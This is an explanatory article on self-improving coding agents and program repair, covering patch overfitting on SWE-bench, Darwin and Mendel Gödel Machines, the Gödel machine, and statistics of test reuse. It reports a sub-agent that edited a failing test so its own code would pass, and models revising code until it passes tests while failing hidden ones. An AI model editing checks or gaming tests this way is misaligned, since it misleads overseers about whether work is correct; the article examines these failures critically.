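Programs were writing their own repairs well before language models could. The best-known early system, GenProg, starts with a faulty program and a test suite. It edits lines that the failing tests run, either by deleting statements or by inserting and swapping in statements copied from elsewhere in the program. It then runs the tests on each variant, breeds new variants from those that pass the most, and stops when one passes them all. GenProg never invents a statement, so any statement a repair needs must already be somewhere in the program. In a 2012 study, Claire Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

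The weak point is the rule of accepting any repair that passes the tests. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the published repairs, or patches, from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. Most of the patches gave wrong outputs even on the test inputs, but the systems had accepted them because of errors in the software that evaluated the patches. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were incorrect, and each amounted to a single change that deleted something the program was supposed to do.

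A repair can make a failing test pass just by deleting code. Suppose the delivery program has a check that stops it with an error whenever an address has no house number, and one test fails because its address has none. Deleting the check makes that test pass. If no other test confirms that the program rejects incomplete addresses, the whole suite passes, and the company starts promising delivery times for parcels that its drivers can't deliver.

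To find out how much the search had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair system that only deletes functionality. Kali produced at least as many correct patches as each of the three earlier systems, and at least as many patches that passed the tests. Some of its patches could be correct because deleting something is occasionally the right repair. Kali has the same role as the placebo in İşcan's experiment. If a system that can only delete does as well as one that searches through thousands of edits, there is no evidence that the search helped.

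In the same reanalysis, Qi and colleagues reported better results for ClearView, a system that learns which conditions hold while a program runs normally and uses them to write patches against attacks. ClearView successfully patched 9 of 10 security vulnerabilities, and they judged at least 4 of those patches correct.

Researchers now call a patch "plausible" if it passes every available test, and "overfitting" if it passes them but is still wrong. Patches from language models can also overfit. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) names several well-known systems whose patches overfit, including Google's Passerine, and cites an estimate that SWE-bench results put the share of problems solved 6.2 percentage points too high on average.

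Part of the reason is how the benchmark checks a patch. When human developers fix a problem, they usually change some test files as well, and SWE-bench runs only those files. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that skipping the other test files inflates scores significantly, since a patch can break something that only the skipped files test. It also introduced PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests on which a model's patch and the human one behave differently. A difference shows a reviewer where to look, but it doesn't prove that the model's patch is wrong, because a problem can have more than one acceptable fix.

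The problem is worse when the model is given the tests while it writes the repair, as it is in a self-repairing program. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) examined 220 cases in which a model's code had failed model-generated tests. The model then revised its code with those tests in view. The revised code passed them in 22 cases, but in 14 of those it failed the benchmark's hidden tests. A program that relied on the generated tests would have kept all 22 revisions, of which at most 8 were good. With so few cases, the true share of bad revisions could be between about 40 and 80 per cent, though a second model, GPT-4o, showed a similar pattern.

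One remedy is to hide the tests and tell the model only whether its code passed. When the researchers did this, fewer revisions passed the generated tests, but the share that overfitted stayed high. A model that learns only whether it passed can still keep guessing until a revision passes.

İşcan's small models showed the same weakness, often writing code that passed the usual tests but failed the larger hidden set. These results come from different models and different kinds of test, so they don't establish a trend, and today's strongest models may overfit less often. But the OpenAI audit showed that tests also reject working solutions, so a program that relies on its tests can accept a faulty repair or reject a working one.

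Overfitting does more harm in a self-editing agent than in an ordinary software project. A bad patch to a delivery program produces bad delivery times, but an agent that puts a bad patch into its own editing tool may then use that tool to write every later repair.

### Faults without a failing line

A fault can also lie in an agent's design, even when every line does what its programmer intended. The first version of Robeyns and colleagues' agent could change a file only by rewriting the whole file. The tool worked, but it was slow and expensive, and the agent had five minutes for each problem. That version solved 17 per cent of its SWE-bench problems, so any line that runs on every problem would have an Ochiai score of √0.83, or 0.91, whether or not it had anything to do with the failures.

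An agent can use its logs instead. A log of one attempt contains everything the model wrote, each tool it called and what the tool returned. A model that reads the log might find that the agent spent most of its five minutes copying out a long file to change one word, and might propose a tool that changes only that word.

Robeyns and colleagues built their loop around this kind of diagnosis. The agent runs on a set of benchmark problems, and the results go into an archive. The best version so far then reads the archive, chooses one improvement and edits its own code to produce the next version, so there is no separate improver.

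In one published round, a helper within the agent (a "sub-agent") compared earlier versions, examined the problems on which they had done best and worst, and recommended a new feature. A second sub-agent wrote the feature and its tests. When the tests failed, it attributed the failure to one of the tests and edited that test. A third sub-agent checked the result separately. The round took about ten minutes. Because the agent had written the tests itself, the first outside check was the next benchmark run.

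The "best" version is the one with the highest utility, a weighted sum of the benchmark score (half the weight), speed and low cost (a quarter each). Cost above $10 per problem and time above 300 seconds don't lower the utility further, but running out of time halves the result. Under this proxy, an agent that gave up on every problem immediately would get 0.5, nearly the same as one that solved every problem but used almost all its time and money. The benchmark scores rose, so the agent evidently didn't do this.

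The main run lasted 15 rounds and cost about $7,000 in model fees. It used 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, 50 from LiveCodeBench (a set of competition-style programming problems), and two sets the agent had put together when the researchers prompted it to, one for editing files and one for finding where a program defines a name. Some of the versions scored as follows.

| Version | What the agent had changed | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | File editing | Finding definitions |
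|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 17 | 65 | 82 | 35 |
| 3 | Better tool for partial edits | 22 | 64 | 82 | 33 |
| 4 | Simpler tests for its own code | 38 | 54 | 88 | 31 |
| 8 | Shorter reports of each edit | 27 | 64 | 93 | 33 |
| 9 | Tool for finding definitions | 47 | 61 | 88 | 40 |
| 13 | Shorter reports again | 27 | 61 | 86 | 40 |
| 14 | Faster tool for finding definitions | 53 | 67 | 94 | 34 |

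*Scores in per cent.*

The SWE-bench score rose from 17 to 53 per cent, with several drops along the way. The researchers credit the editing tools, and especially the tool for finding definitions, which uses the grammatical structure of the code instead of searching it as plain text. The evidence is strongest for that tool, because both the score for finding definitions and the SWE-bench score rose when the agent added it.

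Nobody tested any edit on its own, however, so the gains in the table can't be reliably credited to particular edits. Version 4 scored 38 per cent on SWE-bench, up from 22, but its only listed change was to simplify some tests, which can hardly have solved eight more problems. Comparing neighbouring versions is also unreliable because each new version starts from the best one so far, which may not be the one before it. With only 50 problems, chance alone can also move a score by several points. Versions 9 to 15 average about 45 per cent, which is probably a fairer figure than the best version's 53.

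The researchers caution that their five-minute limit is short for SWE-bench problems, so the starting agent scored lower than its language model might have with more time. Much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing, which usually matters less on this benchmark. Some of the rise from 17 to 53 therefore came from adapting to the time limit.

Editing the scaffold barely improved the agent in a second run, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where the model was already strong. The o3-mini model alone scores 87 per cent on the mathematics and 79 per cent on the science, while the agent averaged 76 per cent across both. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that steps added to encourage reasoning interrupted a model already trained to reason.

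The agent also had trouble thinking of new kinds of improvement. Of the 14 changes the researchers list, ten concern editing files and four concern finding code. They found that the first ideas in a run strongly influenced the later ones, so a run that began with poor ideas tended to produce variations on them.

### Comparing several attempts

A single log is weak evidence about an agent's design, because a failure might come from a habit that hurts the agent across problems or from something peculiar to that problem. Most earlier systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, base each rewrite on the log of one failed attempt. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the agent several logs to compare.

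Their system, published in August 2026, keeps an archive of agents, each descended from an earlier one by a rewrite. It has three ways to choose the evidence for the next rewrite:

- It can use one agent's log from one failed problem, as before.
- It can use the same agent's logs from two problems, at least one of them a failure, and ask the agent to look for a pattern that they share or that separates them.
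- It can use the logs of two agents from different branches of the archive that tried the same problem. If one of them solved it, the agent that failed studies the difference and rewrites itself.

In the last case, the failing agent has to work out from the log what the other agent did differently and build that into its own scaffold, since the system doesn't copy code from one to the other. When all three options are available, the system picks the single log 10 per cent of the time and each kind of comparison 45 per cent of the time.

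Comparing two attempts should help for much the same reason that the Ochiai formula works, and Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose an agent has 100 parts and each problem needs 5 of them to work. If the agent fails because one part is faulty, the log of that failure narrows the search to 5 parts, and a random guess is right 20 per cent of the time. If the same faulty part causes a second failure, the agent can search only the parts that both problems need. These are the faulty part and, on average, only about 0.16 others (4 × 4/99), so a random guess is right at least 86 per cent of the time.

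The calculation depends on the assumption that the two failures have the same cause. If they had different causes, the two problems would usually have no parts in common, and comparing them would not help locate the fault. The researchers also ran simulations in which comparison beat single logs, but they had set in advance how much more often a rewrite based on a comparison would succeed. When they set that advantage to zero, comparison made no difference to the results.

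In the real experiments, two early agents failed a JavaScript exercise about whether two chess queens can attack each other. A descendant of one of them solved it after it began reading the tests before writing any code and treating the names, values and error messages in them as exact requirements. An agent on a different branch, which had failed the exercise, then compared its log with that of a successful agent. The rewrite that followed gave it the same habit, and the new version solved the exercise. The habit is sensible for a programmer, but it is aimed at satisfying the tests, so its value depends on how good they are.

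The main comparison is with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system that manages its archive in nearly the same way but uses only single failures. Both systems started from the same agent and the same language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had 200 test runs and 24 rewrites. The last two rows of the table give results for the agents developed on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, and then tested without further rewriting.

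| Problems | Starting agent | Single failures | With comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

*Per cent solved, on about 60 problems in each row.*

Comparisons did better in every row. They led by only three problems on SWE-bench Verified, which could easily be luck, and by about nine on Polyglot. The final Polyglot agent also solved 210 of the 225 exercises in the full set. It did about as well on the roughly 165 exercises that had played no part in its development as on the rest, so it had not merely adapted to the exercises used to select it.

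The greater uncertainty comes from each system apparently having had only one run per benchmark, since a lucky rewrite early in a run benefits every agent descended from it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how often they could repeat the experiment.

Without comparisons across problems, the system scored 79.7 per cent on Polyglot. Without comparisons between branches, it scored 74.6 per cent, slightly below the 77.9 per cent of the older system, which makes no comparisons. So there is no sign that comparing one agent's own attempts helps by itself. The system reached its high score only when it used both kinds of comparison, and with one run of each version, it's hard to tell whether the combination or chance was responsible.

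Liu and colleagues also conclude that diagnosing an agent from its logs is a different skill from fixing bugs. They repeated the SWE-bench Verified experiment with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has more than twice as many weights as the general model and was specially trained in coding, but does worse in science and mathematics. Its agent improved from 33.3 to 41.7 per cent, far below the 78.3 per cent that the general model's agent reached. The researchers attribute the gap to the coding model's poorer diagnosis.

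The idea is plausible, but the experiment gives it little support. On 60 problems, the coding model's agent solved five more after its rewrites, and the general model's agent solved six more. Nearly all of the gap between them existed before either had rewritten anything. The general model also scored 21 points higher on LiveCodeBench, so it may have been the better programmer. A more direct test would give both models the same logs, have a single model write the repairs from each one's diagnoses, and compare the resulting agents.

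## Deciding whether a rewrite is an improvement

A program can decide whether to keep a rewrite by requiring a mathematical proof that the new version is better, or by running both versions and comparing the results. Working systems nearly always compare results. The best-known design that relies on proof is still worth studying closely, because it spells out everything a program would need to know to be certain that a rewrite is an improvement.

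### Proof: the Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program divides the computer's time between an ordinary problem solver, which may be mediocre, and a proof searcher, which looks for rewrites and for proofs that they would help.

A proof that something would help needs a precise goal. Schmidhuber supplies a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect from the current step t until the end of its life at step T:

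u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything the environment might do, weighted by probability. The delivery program might get one point for every parcel that arrives within ten minutes of the predicted time. Searching for proofs takes steps that the program could have used to make predictions.

The proofs start from axioms, statements that the machine takes as given. The axioms cover:

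- how each operation of the hardware changes the machine's memory
- the program's own initial code, which it can contain for the same reason that a quine can
- which inputs count as rewards and what each operation costs
- what the designers know about how the environment responds
- arithmetic and probability theory
- the utility function

Outside data enter proofs through a special instruction that turns the current contents of any part of memory into a time-stamped theorem. For example, a recorded delivery time could be used as a step in a proof.

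The proof searcher doesn't write out proofs one by one. It runs short programs, called proof techniques, that generate proofs, and it gives shorter techniques more time. A technique can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording an observation, so it can't produce an invalid proof. It also proposes a rewrite, and the search succeeds when it proves this statement:

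u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(don't switch at time t₁)

The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or even the utility function. A new utility function has to be better according to the old one, so the machine can't adopt one just because it gives higher scores.

"Don't switch" means the machine keeps searching and may find something better later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the current searcher might produce. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal. The proof also accounts for later rewrites, since u already includes their effects on future reward.

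This optimality assumes that someone can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, because the machine could prove any rewrite useful from contradictory axioms. It is also relative to those axioms and to the initial searcher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a provable rewrite, and the machine won't make any improvement that it can't prove.

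Consistent axioms can still be false. Two hundred delivery records can't prove on their own that a Saturday table will help next month. The proof would also need an axiom that connects past Saturdays with future ones, for instance that traffic speeds on each day of the week keep the same distribution. If the street market then closes for good, that axiom is false, and the rewrite makes the predictions worse even though the proof is still valid.

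### Why no full Gödel machine exists

One obstacle is the length of the search. If the language has 64 instructions, a proof technique of 20 instructions gets about 1 in 64²⁰ of the search steps, or one in 10³⁶. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second could take some 40 billion years to reach that technique's first step. Schmidhuber proves that his searcher needs at most a constant multiple of the time that the best technique would need on its own, but for this technique the constant is about 10³⁶. The machine could reduce this constant by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to find a proof for that rewrite. Designers could shorten the search by supplying useful theorems as extra axioms, though Schmidhuber leaves open which ones.

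The other obstacle is the axioms, which for a coding agent of 2026 would have to describe a language model with billions of weights and the problem reports that people will send it. Nobody knows how to prove that an extra sentence in a prompt raises the expected number of solved problems. Logic also limits what any program can prove about its successor.

People keep most changes to their software because the changes did well in tests, without proving that they are useful. This counts against Schmidhuber's reply that humans can't do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. His better point is that some useful proofs may be easy. For example, doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is clearly worth a moment's work, and the machine can prove that without calculating the exact utility of making the change or of not making it.

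He also argues against relying on tests. If the goal is total reward over a lifetime, fully testing one behaviour takes the whole lifetime and leaves no time to use the result. Short benchmark tasks avoid this problem by measuring a proxy for lifetime reward, but the measurements are noisier than they look.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose an agent solves 36 of 60 tasks, or 60 per cent. If the tasks are a random sample of the work it will face, this score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/60), or 6.3 percentage points. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the score and the agent's true success rate. A second agent tested separately has about the same standard error, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(6.3² + 6.3²), or about 9 points. If a program kept every rewrite that scored higher than the current version, it would keep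 about a quarter of the rewrites that lowered its true success rate from 60 to 55 per cent.

A reliable comparison needs far more tasks. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists and ask for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80 per cent power. For a rise from 60 to 65 per cent, the number of tasks per agent is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.65 × 0.35)/0.05² ≈ 1,470

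The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the distances, in standard errors, that correspond to a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many.

The program can reduce the number by running both versions on the same tasks, because tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out. If the new version alone solves a share b of the tasks and the old version alone solves a share c, the last bracket in the formula becomes b + c − (b − c)². In every row below, the true gain is 5 points.

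| Only the new version solves | Only the old version solves | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 150 |
| 10% | 5% | 460 |
| 15% | 10% | 780 |
| 26% | 21% | 1,470 |

The last row assumes that the two versions' successes are independent, and there the saving disappears. A small edit to an agent usually leaves most results unchanged, so the upper rows are more typical. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, used such a paired test on the ten best entries in a machine-learning competition on the website Kaggle. The entries tended to fail on the same examples, which made the paired test much more powerful. Even so, with 8,400 examples, only two of the nine runners-up differed significantly from the leader after correction for the nine comparisons.

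Pairing doesn't remove the agent's own randomness, because a language model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) report an agent that scored 51.7 per cent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In three more runs on the same tasks, the unchanged agent scored 38.3, 45.0 and 43.3 per cent. Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise, but not the chance that those 60 tasks happened to be unusually easy or hard for the agent.

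### One test set, many rewrites

The 51.7 per cent was probably high for another reason. The researchers chose that agent because it had the best score in its search, which favours lucky scores. If 80 versions all had a true success rate of 60 per cent and their scores on 60 tasks varied independently, the best score would average about 75 per cent. A program that used that score to measure progress would record a gain of about 15 points when there had been none.

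A standard calculation limits how far such scores can mislead. Hoeffding's inequality states that the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, misses the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k versions misses by that much can't exceed the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), which gives 2k exp(−2ε²n). Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for ε gives

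ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n))

For 80 versions and 60 tasks, ε is 0.26, so we can guarantee only that every score is within 26 points of its true rate, with 95 per cent confidence. The margin falls to 14 points with 200 tasks, and reaching 5 points takes about 1,600. These margins are cautious because they hold whatever the true rates are. The number of versions has little effect. With 800 versions instead of 80, the margin on 60 tasks grows only from 26 to 29 points.

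That holds only if someone chooses all the versions before seeing any scores, but a self-improving program uses the scores to decide what to write next.

### Rewrites that respond to earlier scores

Blum and Hardt describe a simple way to exploit a test that reports scores. For example, if a test has 60 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, someone could fill in 800 answer sheets by tossing a coin and submit them all. The best sheet would score about 70 per cent. The person would then take every sheet that scored above half and, for each question, choose the most common answer among them.

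The combined sheet, which is the vote of all the sheets that scored above half, will get about 98 per cent. Each of those sheets agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds these small advantages together. On 60 new questions, the same method of guessing falls back to 50 per cent. The formula for 800 fixed versions gives a ceiling of 79 per cent, but it doesn't apply to the combined sheet, which depends on the other sheets' scores and so couldn't have been fixed in advance.

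A self-editing program may unintentionally reach a misleadingly high score by accumulating small changes that each happened to raise it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, produced this effect with an ordinary method of analysis. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no predictor could truly be right more than half the time. They split the examples evenly into a training set and a holdout set, kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both, and predicted the label by a vote of the 500 strongest. The resulting predictor scored over 63 per cent on both sets.

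Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts a program called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst may do anything with the training set. When the analyst asks a question, such as what share of tasks a version solves, Thresholdout computes the answer on both sets. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, it returns the training answer. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The threshold is also slightly random, which makes it harder to probe.

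An analyst whose training results match the holdout results therefore learns almost nothing about the holdout set and has little to adapt to. With Thresholdout, the analyst in the random-label experiment got a valid estimate of the predictor's accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried a weak but real signal, and the analyst still found a good predictor.

The formal guarantee is hard to use for coding agents. The theorem requires a holdout set of about 54 million tasks to answer 80 questions to within 5 points at 95 per cent confidence, with a budget of 10. This requirement is evidently very conservative, since the experiments worked with 10,000 examples and looser settings. But with 60 training tasks and 60 holdout tasks, an agent's two scores would differ by more than 4 points by chance about two-thirds of the time, which would soon use up the budget.

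Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It compares each new entry with the best so far. If the entry is better by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the entry's score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the competitor learns only that the entry didn't improve on it by the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the published score can improve only about 20 times, however many entries arrive.

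Restricting the answers helps because it limits how many different versions the program could write in response. An even stricter rule would reveal only "accept" or "reject" and close the test after the fifth acceptance. Over 80 rounds, the possible sequences of verdicts could lead to about 26 million different versions. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions, so about 1,040 tasks are enough to guarantee every score to within 10 points, compared with about 400 for 80 versions fixed in advance. The Ladder reveals more, so its theorem requires roughly 40,000 tasks to guarantee the best score to within 10 points.

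The protection weakens when one competitor holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a data requirement that grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A self-editing program that kept a separate best score for each branch of its archive would presumably need data in proportion to the number of branches.

Reusing a test often does less damage in practice than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 entries from the Kaggle contest through a variant of the Ladder that publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. The ranking hardly changed, because the contestants had barely overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who check only whether they have beaten their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.

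Self-editing agents probably run a greater risk than those contestants, because an agent usually reads the logs of the tasks it failed, and a log contains far more information than a score. To benefit from either method, the agent would have to base its rewrites on one set of tasks and receive only restricted answers about another.

### Undoing changes that don't last

A program that works continuously can also keep a change provisionally and judge it by the results that follow. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that does this. From time to time, its success-story algorithm reviews the changes still in force and undoes those that were not followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. The average reward since each surviving change has to exceed the average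 since the change before it, and the average since the first change has to exceed the average over the learner's whole life. If either condition fails, the algorithm removes the latest change and checks again.

Suppose the delivery program makes 100 accurate predictions a day for 100 days. It then adopts one rewrite and makes 120 a day for the next 100 days, then adopts a second and makes 110 a day for another 100 days. On day 300, it has averaged 110 accurate predictions a day over its whole life, 115 since the first rewrite and 110 since the second. The second rewrite fails the test because 110 is less than 115, so the algorithm undoes it. The first rewrite stays because 115 is more than 110.

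If a rewrite has no immediate benefit but leads to better rewrites, the method credits it with the rise in reward that follows them. A mistaken acceptance isn't final, because every later check covers all the surviving changes.

The algorithm's weakness is that it compares different periods. If snow fell during the last 100 days, the second rewrite may have been excellent and the weather responsible for the poor result. The rule also doesn't account for chance, and a program that undoes a good rewrite has to discover it again. A randomised trial would rule out the weather as the cause, but it would measure only the short-term gain. Schmidhuber himself ranks the algorithm below the Gödel machine in theory, because it doesn't necessarily favour the provably best changes. Unlike the Gödel machine, though, it has run on real computers and solved a task that was complex for its time.

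### Ranking rewrites before testing them: SIFT

Testing a rewrite thoroughly is expensive. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, running one agent on 50 programming exercises with the model o3-mini cost about $6. At that price, testing one version on 1,470 tasks would cost about $176, and testing 80 versions would cost over $14,000. The Darwin Gödel Machine saves money by giving each new version a short test first. Fu and colleagues' system, SIFT, adds an opinion, which costs even less than a short test.

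In SIFT, a language model judge compares the source code of two versions of the agent and predicts which will perform better, without seeing any tasks or scores. The judge compares each new version with up to ten strong earlier ones. Each comparison costs 4.4 cents, so ten cost 44 cents, about a fourteenth of the price of the 50-task test.

The verdicts may contradict one another, so SIFT combines them with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. The model assigns each version i a strength θᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ). A version with strength 3 would beat one with strength 1 three times out of four. SIFT fits the strengths that best explain the verdicts so far, after adding a small number of imaginary wins and losses to every pair so that one early win can't push a new version's strength to infinity.

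The next rewrite starts from a version that SIFT draws at random, with a probability proportional to

exp(−judge rank − test rank)/(1 + number of earlier draws)

SIFT is most likely to build on the highest-ranked versions (the best rank is 0), but each time it picks a version, it is less likely to pick that one again. A new version must pass a check on four tasks before it joins the queue for the 50-task test. While the version waits, SIFT uses the parent's test score for it and can already build on it.

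The final scores below are for all 225 exercises in Polyglot.

| Model running the agent | Judge | Before | After | Total cost | Judging alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 20.0 | 31.1 | $34.30 | $4.10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | GPT-5.4 | 20.0 | 32.0 | $33.70 | $9.70 |
| o3-mini | GPT-5.4 | 14.2 | 35.1 | $86.80 | $15.70 |

*Scores in per cent.*

The runs took between two and seven hours. The paper gives two different costs for the o3-mini run, one of them $150, but both are far below the $22,000 or more that it cites for earlier searches on SWE-bench. Most of the time saved came from writing and testing rewrites in parallel, and a smaller amount came from the judge's early assessments.

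The gains over the starting agents are large enough to trust, but SIFT's lead over rival systems is less certain. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5 per cent, one or two exercises behind SIFT's 31.1. With o3-mini, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7 per cent and SIFT without a judge reached 29.8. Three further SIFT runs with o3-mini scored between 32.0 and 35.6 per cent, so an advantage with that model is plausible, although each alternative has only one reported score.

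The Qwen run also shows how much selection can inflate a score. The agent rose from 16 to 38 per cent, a gain of 22 points, on the 50 exercises that guided the search. It gained 11 points on the full set, which Fu and colleagues treat as held-out although it includes those 50.

The best evidence for the judge comes from TerminalBench, a set of 89 long tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search and averaged 29.2 per cent on the full set. The version with the highest search score solved 19 of the 50 but averaged 28.1 per cent over three full runs, slightly worse than the starting agent. The version the judge chose solved 18 of the 50 and averaged 36.7 per cent on the full set.

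The judge's reason, which it found in the code, was that the high scorer's main addition, a tool for checking its own work, was switched off by default. The new command tool also started a fresh session on every call, although it was described as preserving the old one. A test score can't show that a new feature never ran, and a program that relied on the score alone would have kept this version as its best.

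Each judge was tested in only one search on TerminalBench, so luck may account for part of the gap. The judge's rankings matched the test scores more closely when it was given whole files (a correlation of 0.68) than when it was given only the edits (0.40). In the strongest runs, the judge was a more capable model than the one running the agent, so some of the improvement may have come from the judge's knowledge of programming. With the weaker GPT-5-mini as judge, the o3-mini agent reached 31.6 per cent on Polyglot, only four exercises more than with no judge.

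## Many rounds of self-editing: what coding agents gained and whether it carried over

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best-known coding agent to have edited itself over many rounds. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) replaced Schmidhuber's requirement of a proof with tests on benchmark tasks. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In 2026, two other groups got large gains from agents that edited themselves without seeing any task scores, which makes it less clear what the scores contributed to the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains.

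### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The system starts with an archive of one coding agent. Zhang and colleagues kept this agent simple to leave room for improvement. It has one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and the editing tool can only show or replace a whole file.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent, the archived agent that will rewrite itself. The system draws parents at random, in proportion to this weight:

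weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the share of tasks the agent has solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20 per cent, also with no children, gets 0.047, so the system is about ten times less likely to draw it. Once the better agent has nine children that can edit code, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two have nearly equal chances.

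A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses one failed task by reading the parent's code, the task's log, and the task's hidden tests and their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a problem report. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handles the report like any other coding task, but edits its own code.

The new agent first attempts 10 tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. If it solves over 40 per cent of these 60 and is one of the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140. Only promising agents get the longest test because running 60 SWE-bench tasks with Claude costs about $350.

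The system archives every new agent that runs and can still edit code, however badly it scores. About half of the agents in the SWE-bench run met this condition. A misleading score changes how often the system builds on an agent but can't remove a working agent from the archive, so the loop tolerates noisy scores better than a rule that keeps only higher scorers. Two ancestors of the final agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents.

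The system could edit only the agent's scaffold. It could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents, which are in a different file from the agent in the released *Darwin Gödel Machine* code. It also could not change the benchmark's tests, the o1 diagnosis or the language models' weights.

### What 80 rounds produced

The earliest changes leading to the best agent included a tool for viewing selected lines of a file and a tool for replacing one exact piece of text. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and asked a model to pick the best. The run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. At the end, the best agent solved 50 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 51 per cent for the best open-source, human-designed agent using the same model.

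A rise of 30 points on 200 tasks is much too large to be noise, but the tasks are a narrow sample. About three-quarters come from Django, a framework for building websites, and the rest from only two other projects in the benchmark. Sixty of the 200 tasks also guided the rewrites.

A second run, on Polyglot, allows a better check of whether the gains carried over. On the 50 exercises that guided this search, the agent's score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. On the full set of 225, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Subtracting the 50 search exercises leaves a rise from about 14 to 29 per cent on the other 175. This is approximate because the agents may have solved different exercises when they attempted the full set. The search score therefore overstated the gain, but most of the gain carried over to the other exercises.

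After one early rewrite, the agent discarded any finished patch that was empty or changed only test files and started again, up to two more times. This rule makes sense on SWE-bench, where every task requires a change to the program itself. But if a user asked only for new tests, the agent would discard a correct answer. Testing the agent on Polyglot wouldn't reveal this problem, because those exercises also require changes to the program.

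### Removing parts of the system

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. In one, the original agent made every edit, so the agent doing the editing never improved. Another had no archive and always edited its latest working agent. The third kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
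|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Original agent writes every rewrite | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always edits the highest scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |

*Best scores in per cent, on the tasks used during the search.*

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, the system barely improved on SWE-bench and didn't improve at all on Polyglot, because each bad rewrite became the starting point for the next. The version that always edited the highest-scoring agent did much better, so most of the benefit came from being able to return to an earlier agent. The rest came from sometimes building on agents that were not yet the best.

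Keeping the improver fixed lowered the score by about 10 points on each benchmark. On Polyglot that is five exercises, which could be luck in a single comparison. But the full system averaged 40.7 per cent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 28 per cent scored with a fixed improver would be unusually low for it. It is unknown how much the reduced versions vary from run to run, because each had only one reported run.

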